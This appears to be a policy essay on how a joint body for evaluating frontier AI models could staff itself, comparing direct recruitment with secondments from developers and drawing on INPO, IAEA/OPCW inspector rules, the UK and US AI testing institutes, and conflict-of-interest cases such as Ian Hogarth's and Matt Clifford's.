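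The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, considered whether the oil industry could copy the nuclear industry's INPO. It wanted chief executives to press their peers to improve safety. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission saw some similarities between the two industries. The reputation of each depends on its worst performers, neither can operate without the government's permission, and no government body could match the companies' depth of expertise. But the commission thought the model would be harder to apply to oil, partly because the nuclear industry had so few companies and sites.

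AI developers have the expertise and, to some extent, the shared reputation. If an AI model helped someone cause mass deaths, every developer would probably face new restrictions and perhaps a halt. But the nuclear companies felt threatened by much smaller accidents, such as Three Mile Island, which released little radiation and still changed the whole industry. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or leaks data, its developer's competitors may gain customers.

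Lawmakers could make the developers more dependent on each other by requiring all of them to help pay for a catastrophe that one of them caused, as reactor owners do. Anthropic would then have a financial reason to worry about safety at xAI. An insurer owned jointly by the developers could charge higher premiums to those with poor grades. It would struggle to set fair premiums at first, because there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on, but even rough differences in premiums would make a poor grade cost money.

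The small number of AI developers is a disadvantage here, whereas INPO looked hard to copy in the oil industry because that industry had so many companies. When INPO inspects a company's plant, it can choose peers from 25 other companies, most of which have never competed with the one being inspected. A joint AI body that excluded a developer's own staff from an evaluation would have four companies to choose from, all direct rivals. Peer visits would also bring back the mixed incentives of the 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic judged each other.

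A joint AI evaluation body's workload wouldn't be much larger than INPO's. Inspecting 66 sites once every two years means 33 inspections a year. If each took 20 people ten working days, as at Nine Mile Point, INPO's evaluators would spend about 6,600 days a year on site. If five developers each released four major models a year, and 20 people spent 20 working days on each model, the work would take 8,000 days a year, or about 36 people working full time. But INPO can plan its visits years ahead, whereas several developers might release models in the same month and need all 36 people at once.

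Bringing in peers for short visits, as INPO does, would work well for a joint AI body. Someone who leaves a developer for two or four weeks is unlikely to miss a promotion because of it, so the employer has fewer hidden ways to punish them than Calder had with Karen Holt. The joint body's permanent staff would still choose the tests, set the grade and write the report. But short visits don't protect secrets, because an engineer can learn a competitor's most valuable idea in an afternoon and be back at work with it the following week.

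Private grades would be much riskier to copy. They work in the American nuclear industry because executives care about their standing with one another, the insurer uses the grades, and the NRC can close a plant. A private grade for an AI model would at first lack all three. Philadelphia Electric ignored private criticism for years even though the NRC could close its plants, and an AI developer competing to release a model first would have more reason to do the same. Until a regulator or an insurer acts on the grades, a joint AI body would probably need to publish them.

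## When do joint bodies recruit individuals instead?

Joint bodies tend to employ their own people when members distrust each other too much to accept a rival's employee as an inspector. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) hire their inspectors directly. Those inspectors can find that a country has been hiding a weapons programme, and few governments would accept that finding from a hostile government's employee.

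### The rules of the international civil service

Both organisations follow staffing rules that the United Nations adopted in 1945. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and it commits governments not to try to influence the staff. A joint AI body would need both rules, because a tester's promise to ignore a former employer works better if the employer has also agreed not to try to influence the tester.

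Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main considerations in hiring, then asks the UN to recruit from as many countries as it can. The UN sets a target range for each country's share of certain professional posts. The formula gives 40% weight to membership, which counts equally for every country, 55% to budget contribution, and 5% to population. An AI body that balanced its recruits by former employer in the same way would take the most people from its largest funder.

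UN officials also have immunity from legal action over what they say, write and do in their official work. The Secretary-General can waive this immunity, and must do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the UN. Similar immunity would mainly protect AI evaluators from developers that sued over damaging reports. Only governments can grant immunity, so a private body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to rely on insurance and lawyers.

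Article 100 covers secondees too, but it did little to protect Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN in New York. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet post, which he would not have had if the UN had hired him directly. His supervisors thought highly of his work and wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract run out that December, arguing that a secondee had no right to expect another one. The UN's staff tribunal accepted this argument, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the judgment.

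### How countries can refuse a nuclear inspector

The IAEA advertises inspectors' jobs, and people apply as individuals. They normally need a technical degree and several years of relevant experience, which many gained in their own country's nuclear industry or at its nuclear regulator. New inspectors get about three months of basic training. Most start on a three-year contract and leave within seven years, although the agency keeps some longer. Its statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum.

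A country can refuse an inspector the IAEA has hired. Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA sends the government the inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. In either case, the IAEA has to propose somebody else, but if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter goes to its board. Many countries have also signed an additional agreement that treats three months of silence as acceptance.

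Governments can weaken inspections without banning them by rejecting individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran.

AI developers would probably want a similar right, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI could reasonably object to a tester who had resigned from it in anger a month earlier. But a developer with an unlimited right of refusal could exclude the people best at finding flaws in its models. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country can strike an inspector off its list in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't ask for anyone on that team to be removed. An AI body could adopt a similar restriction by requiring developers to make any objections months before a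 model arrives for testing.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit

The OPCW describes itself as a non-career organisation. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and most staff must leave after seven. The limit gives more countries a turn at supplying staff and brings in people who have recently worked in the chemical industry or the armed forces. It may also keep inspectors from getting too comfortable with the sites they visit.

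Fixed terms cause a steady loss of experienced people. When the OPCW suddenly had to deal with Syria's chemical arsenal in September 2013, its executive council authorised it to rehire inspectors whose terms had recently expired. Experienced inspectors have since become harder to replace. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023, so few new recruits will ever have handled a chemical weapon.

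AI evaluators' inside knowledge of how developers train models may be out of date in a year or two, but their skill at designing tests and arguing with developers over results should keep improving. A seven-year limit on service would be too long to keep that knowledge current, and the body would lose the skill its evaluators had built up.

Direct employment also leaves an organisation's leaders vulnerable to pressure from its members. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and the member countries voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears the OPCW's staff disputes, ruled the dismissal unlawful. Bustani received damages but didn't get his job back.

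### Former company researchers in the British government

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best example in AI of a body that has hired people away from developers. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), by January 2025 it had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tested 16 models. It began in April 2023 as a government task force modelled on the country's Covid vaccine unit. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models before release, and in November the task force became a permanent institute.

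The early promise of access to models probably helped the institute recruit, since a researcher who left OpenAI for a university would usually have lost that access. The £100 million in public funding and the seniority on offer probably helped too. Jade Leung, for example, is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

Former insiders couldn't get the institute everything it wanted. Early on, the government asked developers for their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that some experiments needed for more confident results could probably only be done inside the companies. As of early 2025, the institute also lacked the expertise to study weights, because most people doing that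 work were still at developers.

### Collin Burns and the American testing centre

The US government's counterpart has had much less stability. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, its testing centre. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. He was out within days. (Kahn spells the name "Colin", but the other outlets use "Collin".)

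Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that he had to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Goldman (2026) adds in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that unnamed officials complained nobody had told them about the appointment.

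The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to go in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership and did not publicly blame Anthropic.

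Burns's past employment at Anthropic is still the most likely reason. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and they were in court. The reports describe a political quarrel with Anthropic, and none mentions a concern that Burns owned shares in the company or would evaluate its models leniently. CAISI also has no general ban on developers' former staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, and Transformer reports that people widely regard the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

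Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the April statement to Mitchell had simply called him the next director. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a senior Democratic congressman, treated both departures as White House removals and asked for the justification. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on November 8, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

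By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told Associated Press that the administration had also asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear the White House will tone down the centre's findings to please the industry.

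Direct employment has worked in that CAISI's staff no longer answer to any developer. But they answer to an administration that has its own disputes and friendships with developers. A body that served several governments could protect its staff better by copying Article 100 and giving its director a fixed term that no single member could cut short.

Money partly explains the contrast with Britain. CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year, including part of a loan. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much, and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers choose what goes into those documents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few excellent recruits can't make up for a small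 budget and constant upheaval.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU gets advice from independent experts without employing them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them, and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU.

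Article 68 of the act sets three conditions for members:

- They need up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI.
- They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models.
- They must be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone when doing the panel's work. They must also declare their interests publicly, so outsiders can check for connections that the Commission missed.

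The second condition rules out anyone who currently works for OpenAI or Google. It is harder to apply to a professor whose laboratory runs on computing credits from Google, or to someone who left OpenAI last month and still holds its shares. The act itself sets no waiting period for former employees. The second condition also makes the first harder to meet, because it excludes most of the people with the most up-to-date knowledge of frontier models.

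Members of a panel like this keep their ordinary jobs, so the panel costs little and can meet quickly, but they can't spend a month testing a model. A joint AI body could use such a panel to check its methods and settle disputes over results, though it would still need full-time testers.

### What direct hiring costs

Matching developers' pay would be expensive. Karen Holt, the engineer in the earlier example, receives about $760,000 a year in salary, bonus and vesting shares. Hiring 24 people at that pay would cost about $18 million a year, more than CAISI's budget. Most recruits accept less because they believe in the work, but relying on this narrows the field to people who can afford the pay cut and who already worry about AI. Developers may then complain that the testers are biased against them.

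Hiring also takes time. The US government needs about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2024. If the clearance process followed the hiring process, a recruit would start classified work about 11 months after the job was advertised. By then, a developer that released a major model every three months would have released three.

Some of that delay is avoidable, because much of the work doesn't require classified information. The British institute's testers kept such information out of companies' models and asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones. They reasoned that a model able to design a difficult experiment with a harmless virus could also design one with a dangerous virus. New recruits could start on tests like these while they waited for clearance. Secondees would also need clearance for classified work, so borrowing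 people doesn't avoid this delay.

Recruits can read papers, talk to former colleagues and test each new model to keep their inside knowledge up to date, but developers publish less and less about their training methods. A body could also hire a few people from developers every year instead of filling every post at the start.

Recruits may also want to return to a developer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, stepped down shortly after President Trump took office in 2025 and later joined Anthropic, Goldman reports. Nothing suggests that Kelly favoured the company while in government. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid upsetting it now. Unlike secondees, who have a job waiting at one developer, recruits might want to keep several happy. Whether such hopes change findings is a question for the research on later careers.

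Government jobs aren't always secure, either. Fortune (2025) reported that when the Trump administration planned layoffs in early 2025, most of the centre's staff were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of federal employment. Someone who gives up shares in a developer to join a public body also takes on that risk.

### Turning evaluation into a profession

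Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want AI evaluation to become a career. They would split a joint body's work into three parts. Neutral funding would pay for writing the standards, developers would help fund and build shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations.

The evaluators would have stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules would stop them from using the job as a stepping stone to a developer. Recruits would come through scholarships that students repay by working in the public interest, as intelligence agencies do to compete with private pay. Developers could lend technical staff at the start, but only to build the tools. Nguyen and colleagues have relevant experience, since Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at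 the agency that houses CAISI.

Making AI evaluation a profession could leave evaluators less dependent on developers for jobs, which higher pay can't do. Doctors and accountants can leave an employer without leaving their field, and they care what other doctors and accountants think of them. An evaluator who could move from METR to the British institute to a licensed auditor would have less need of a job offer from OpenAI.

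But it would take years to build. A student who started a two-year degree in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2029 without having worked on a frontier model. The US has a similar scholarship for cybersecurity, called CyberCorps, whose graduates must work for the government or repay the money. When the government froze hiring in 2025, many couldn't find the public jobs they needed. A joint AI body that set the same terms would have to guarantee its graduates work.

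It is also hard to train people for a job whose methods keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, because models quickly outgrow benchmarks and change after they are tested. Accounting rules stay mostly the same for years, but an exam for AI evaluators written in 2026 could be obsolete before the first candidates passed it. The profession would therefore need to test judgement and statistics more than knowledge of particular models.

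Rules against leaving to work for a developer would cause the most trouble. A strict ban would strengthen evaluators' independence, but it would put off anyone who wasn't sure about spending a career in the field. It could also cut the profession off from developers' knowledge, because engineers would hesitate to join if they could never go back. A ban of a year or two would be a more realistic compromise, especially if the body paid people for part of that period.

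A stable career also depends on the employer lasting. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that the added stability might help attract talent. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but $20 million wouldn't fund many long-term jobs.

### Recruitment and secondment compared

| | Individual recruitment | Secondment |
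|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow, often several months per person | Faster once developers have signed an agreement |
| **Current knowledge** | Good at first, then declines | Good, because each replacement brings newer knowledge |
| **Loyalty** | To the body, though shares and hopes of a later job can weaken it | Divided, because the home employer controls pay and promotion |
| **Cost** | High for the body, which pays the full salary | Lower if the developer pays, but this gives the developer influence |
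| **Continuity** | Good if the body's funding and leadership are secure | Poor, because people leave every year or two |

Recruitment most clearly helps with loyalty. If Holt worked for the joint body and had sold her shares, Calder could no longer cut her income after an unwelcome report.

Secondment is better for a body that has to open within months, since a developer can release an engineer much sooner than a public body can hire one. It also brings in people who would never resign from their companies. If Calder keeps paying Holt, the joint body saves $300,000 a year in salary, but she remains dependent on the company whose models she may have to test.

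Longer appointments give a joint body more continuity but make its staff's inside knowledge less current. Suppose a 60-person body hires everyone straight from developers, staggers their start dates, and keeps each of them for seven years. About nine people leave each year. On average, its staff have 3.5 years of experience as evaluators, and their inside knowledge is also 3.5 years old. If the body uses two-year secondments instead, 30 people leave each year, and both averages fall to one year.

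## Which conflicts of interest do secondees bring, and which rules contain them?

Secondees keep their ties to a developer, which can bias their evaluations. Karen Holt, the engineer on loan from Calder, might go easy on Calder's models because she wants to return there. She might also be too hard on competitors' models, which would please Calder's managers too. If the joint body kept her away from Calder's models, she could no longer go easy on them, but she would spend all her time testing competitors' models.

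### Shares, careers and loyalty

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to measure. A secondee with $2 million in a developer's shares loses $20,000 if a finding lowers the share price by 1%. Most findings wouldn't affect the price, but a recommendation to delay the developer's main model for months might lower it by 10%, which would cost the secondee $200,000.

A secondee's wish to return to her employer can influence her more than her shares in it. A 1% fall in the share price would cost Holt $8,000 on her $800,000 of unvested shares, but Calder could withhold $540,000 in bonus, promotion and new shares without breaking her contract. By contrast, an early employee with $100 million in shares would lose $1 million from the same fall and probably cares less about a promotion.

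Secondees can also be lenient towards their own firm for reasons other than money. Holt may have helped build the safeguards she is testing, and she has probably heard a reasonable explanation for every known flaw.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in early 2026, when most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey's design. On the most important question, the lowest risk staff could report was "less than 50%". Anthropic followed up with the five people who initially gave a different answer. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

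METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. A joint body could make the same mistake if it asked secondees to double-check only the alarming results about their employers.

A secondee could make similar choices to treat a rival harshly, such as picking the tests on which its model is weakest, spending longer trying to break its safeguards, or describing a minor failure as a serious one. False alarms delay useful products and make people trust the body less. But developers will complain about unfairly harsh findings and not about lenient ones, so a body that judged its own fairness by the number of complaints would slowly become too lenient.

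When firms test each other repeatedly, they may go easy on each other without agreeing to do so. Suppose a harsh report costs a developer $10 million and earns its only rival $3 million in extra sales. In a single round, each firm gains $3 million by being harsh, whatever the other does. But each loses $7 million if both are harsh and nothing if both are lenient. Firms that expect many more rounds therefore have a reason to be lenient now, in the hope that the other will be lenient later. The public then gets no warning about either model.

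### Beliefs and friendships

Two evaluators who own no shares in a developer can still read the same result differently. An engineer who has spent five years building models may see a strange answer as a bug, while a colleague who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may see it as an early sign of one. Disclosure forms don't usually ask about such beliefs. They cover personal relationships a little better. The British code for members of public boards, for example, requires them to declare relevant interests of close family, but a former housemate who now runs safety testing at OpenAI would probably not appear on the form.

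A joint body can't sensibly ban beliefs, and a team whose members all agreed would be worse than one with mixed views. It could ask evaluators to write down before a test which results they would consider dangerous. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result or exaggerate a mild one. Friendships are easier to handle, because a director can ask about them privately and assign someone else.

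### What disclosure can do

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Its ban on donations from frontier developers' employees also covers gifts that those employees direct other people to make.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, generally charges its clients a fair market price. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation.

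Apollo wrote these rules for its own staff, and they would fit secondees badly. Holt would have to stay out of evaluations of Calder, but the rule would not stop her from testing Calder's competitors, since she has no shares in them.

Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report and may embarrass a body into choosing a more suitable tester, but it doesn't change what the tester wants. It is also less informative in a body full of secondees, because every report would say that the testers work for the developer's competitors.

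*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that banning anyone with previous ties to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the right expertise. It therefore puts more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their size. That is reasonable for former employees, but a current employee's conflict is much larger, so the same principle calls for much stricter measures.

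### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute, accepted unusually strict terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell directly within the scope of his work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from those in Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, though the department considered it outside that scope.

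The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair. Without that rule, a chair could delay selling after taking office and profit from events the job let them influence.

The rule can be very expensive for secondees. Anthropic's valuation has risen hugely since 2023. Each share rose by less, because part of the increase was money from new investors, but anyone who gave up the gain on their shares still gave up a great deal of money. Few engineers would do that for a one-year posting.

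Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on non-public information. But he remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, so even these terms relied partly on recusal. He had to withdraw from Plural's decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, though the terms made an exception for small, passive holdings through a collective fund.

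Holt couldn't follow Hogarth's example, because she can't sell shares that haven't vested. Calder could instead replace each quarterly instalment of shares with a fixed $100,000 in cash, so that she wouldn't gain from a rise in the company's value that year. If Calder paid the full $400,000 to an independent trustee before her secondment began, it couldn't cancel the money by dismissing her. She would still have a conflict, though a weaker one, because she would expect to receive Calder shares after she returned.

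### Should safety evaluators hold company shares?

Safety evaluators inside developers face the same question, and some have debated it in public. Critics argue that nobody should stand to lose a large sum by concluding that a model is unsafe to train or release. Some Anthropic employees who hold shares reply that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distort their judgement far more than the shares do. One said that the shares had never seemed to matter when they argued internally for safety measures that would cost the company money.

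People don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably doubt the claim. Promising to give the money to charity helps less than it might seem, because a donor who wants to give away more still wants the company to do well.

A joint body has to persuade outsiders, so an evaluator with no shares is more useful to it. Colleagues who own the same shares may find a shareholder's warning more persuasive, because it could lower the value of the shareholder's own stake. But outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and some already dismiss warnings about catastrophe as marketing.

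The best argument against making only safety staff give up their shares is that researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to work on making models more powerful instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, although an employer can also cut a salary.

On balance, the case against holding shares in the developer is stronger for a secondee than for a member of the developer's own safety team. The safety team advises managers who know its members and can question them, while a joint body's report goes to competitors and the public, who can't. The employees who worry more about ties to friends and colleagues are probably right that selling shares is not enough, but that is a reason to address both financial and personal ties.

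### Recusal in a body of 40 secondees

Suppose five developers each lend a joint body eight people. If none of them may test their own employer's models, 32 of the 40 are available for each evaluation, and all 32 work for the tested developer's rivals. If the body also barred rivals' employees, it would have no secondees left to do the evaluation.

Specialists run out much sooner. Suppose the body has six biology specialists, three from Calder and one each from three other developers. Recusal leaves three specialists to evaluate Calder's model but five to evaluate a model from any of the other developers, so Calder gets the weakest biology test because it lent the most biologists.

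A developer could exploit a rule that bars secondees from evaluating their employer's models by lending its best people in the field where its own model is most dangerous. If the body had six biologists, limiting each developer to two of them would leave at least four for every evaluation. Permanent specialists would be better still, because a body with two of its own would never depend entirely on a developer's rivals to evaluate that developer's model.

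Recusal also has to cover the choice of tests, which gave the host so much power in the 60-post example. A strict rule would bar Holt from choosing any test the body will use on Calder, which in practice means most of the body's tests.

### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

In 2026 Matt Clifford tried to combine a public post with a job at a developer. He had chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, since its creation, and had advised the prime minister on AI.

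Science minister McDonald (2026) told Parliament in a letter that officials learned on July 31 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic and agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that people might think benefited Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure that what he learned there didn't give the company an advantage.

Anthropic's announcement on September 2 that Matt Clifford would manage its relations with governments outside North America drew immediate criticism. He was to continue chairing ARIA, which had a commercial licence with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that, according to Anthropic, he had no role in the commercial discussions and couldn't see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that stops information from spreading inside an organisation.

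Two days later, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage.

Clifford decided to resign on September 6, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, and ARIA and Anthropic say the information barrier was not breached.

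The next day, Liam Byrne, chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, wrote to ask what thought the government had given to the appearance of a conflict. His letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), also asked the government to publish the assessments behind its decision. An appearance of bias is a practical problem for a joint AI body, because its reports are only useful if people believe them.

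Clifford agreed to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, under stricter terms. According to McDonald, he had to withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic during that period and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

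A secondee holds a public role and a developer's job at the same time, much as Clifford would have. ARIA funds many kinds of science, so its chair could withdraw from AI decisions and still have work to do. But almost every important decision in an AI evaluation body affects the AI sector, so a secondee under Clifford's final terms could take part in very few. The case is a good reason never to let a secondee run the body. It applies less directly to junior posts, since an engineer who maintains test software would attract much less attention than a chair.

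### Mixed teams and cooling-off periods

A mixed team combines people from several developers with the body's permanent staff. It works best against harshness toward rivals, because a Calder engineer who exaggerates a rival's failure has to convince colleagues who don't benefit from Calder's success. It works less well against mutual leniency, since every developer gains if the body habitually writes lenient reports.

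The body could also check for bias directly by having people from different employers rate the same answers separately. If Calder's secondees rated 30% of a rival's answers as dangerous and everyone else rated 15% that way, the director would have good reason to look into the difference. Calder's people might be biased, but the director shouldn't simply throw out their ratings, because they might know about a danger the others missed.

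Rotating evaluators between developers would give friendships less time to form. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that rotation reduces continuity, because new evaluators have to learn each developer's systems. It also points out that rotation requires enough evaluators to rotate. A body whose secondees leave every year or two already has more turnover than it wants.

Cooling-off periods work better for individual recruits than for secondees. A body could stop a former OpenAI engineer from testing OpenAI's models for a year, by which time some of the engineer's loyalty and inside knowledge would have faded. Secondees remain employed by their home developer, so their loyalty has no such chance to fade. A long ban on returning to work there would defeat the point of a secondment, and few people would volunteer on those terms. Even for recruits, cooling-off periods limit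 careers and can make hiring harder, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes.

### Guaranteed pay and outside review

Guaranteeing Holt's bonus, share grant and return job would remove much of Calder's power to punish her. The agreement should also limit rewards, because if it set only a minimum, Calder could still give her an extra $400,000 in shares after a damaging report on a competitor. A fixed amount would prevent both cuts and extra rewards, but it wouldn't affect her friendships or her pride in Calder's work.

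Outside review can catch problems that secondees and their managers miss, as METR's criticism of the Anthropic survey did. But that review took more than seven weeks, from March 6, 2026, to April 27, when METR delivered the final versions. That is too long for the 30-day pre-release period Hassabis has proposed, so a joint body would have to bring in its reviewers at the start or have them check a sample of the results.

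Outside reviewers need independence too. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it asked for no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

Redactions can still seriously limit outside verification. Anthropic removed confidential material from a later METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and refused to give Byrne's committee the full version. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, defended this in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that the material could help other developers move faster. He a‌ccepted that withholding it also made METR's work hard for others to verify. A joint body could reduce this problem by letting a reviewer see everything and publish only an opinion on whether the evidence supported the findings.

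The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remedy would do for a body that relies on secondees.

| Conflict | Disclosure | Divestment | Recusal | Mixed teams | Cooling-off | Guaranteed pay | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares in the home employer** | Some | A lot | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| **Wish to return** | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little | A lot | Some |
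| **Leniency towards own firm** | Some | Some | A lot | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| **Harshness towards rivals** | Some | Some | None | A lot | Little | Some | A lot |
| **Mutual leniency** | Little | Little | None | Little | Little | Little | A lot |
| **Beliefs and friendships** | Little | None | Some | Some | Little | None | Some |

Mutual leniency is the hardest conflict to contain with rules about individuals, because a secondee could sell every share, stay away from their employer's models, and still judge a rival leniently. Outside review can do much about it only if the reviewers don't depend on the same developers for future contracts.

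### Separating standards, tools and evaluations

Another approach is to give secondees work in which their conflicts matter less. The Council on Foreign Relations plan by Nguyen and colleagues separates standards, testing tools and evaluations, and has developers lend staff only for the tools. An engineering body such as MLCommons could run the tools, and every evaluator would use the same ones, which would make their results comparable. For the evaluations, the plan suggests pairing RAND's experience of national security and classified research with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

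Nguyen and colleagues distrust the simpler solution of a board with an independent majority, because members' interests can shift. They also compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Their plan would still use developers' money, but it would tie multi-year funding to model access in a single agreement, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

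Under this plan, all 40 secondees in the earlier example could work on the tools. None of them would judge a model, so the body wouldn't have to decide which secondees could test which developer's models. But the evaluating institutions would then have to find their own experts on frontier models, and the shortage of such experts was the main reason for borrowing people.

The tools aren't entirely neutral either. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts. A tool that makes ten attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing this at least once, while one that makes 100 has about an 87% chance. Secondees who set the default at ten could make every developer's model look safer, and could truthfully say they did it to save computing power. The people who write the standards should therefore set the minimum number of attempts, and evaluators should be able to raise it.

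### Work that secondees could do

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes writing a test from using it and describes four ways to develop one: a government institute can do it alone, work jointly with outside experts under contract, pay third parties to do it independently, or leave it to the developers. Borrowing secondees is closest to joint work with outside experts, which brings in specialised knowledge and makes oversight easier.

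Some tests are "model-neutral", meaning their authors don't need access to the model that evaluators will later test. For instance, a secondee could write questions about laboratory methods without seeing a competitor's unreleased model or knowing which model would answer them.

Other tests are harder to separate from the evaluation. Someone trying to draw out a model's hidden abilities by hand has to try something, study the response and try again, which can take as much access as running the full evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators may need to know a lot about how a test was made before they can interpret its results. If the person who wrote the test has gone back to a developer by then, the body needs good written records.

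| Task for a secondee | Does it involve judging a developer? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining test software | No | Default settings that make every model look safer |
| Writing model-neutral questions | No | The home employer learns the questions and trains its model on them |
| Teaching permanent staff how developers train models | No | Teaching only the home employer's methods |
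| Trying to break a competitor's safeguards | Yes | Harshness, or leniency that the competitor may return |
| Rating results and recommending a delay | Yes | All the conflicts in the previous table |

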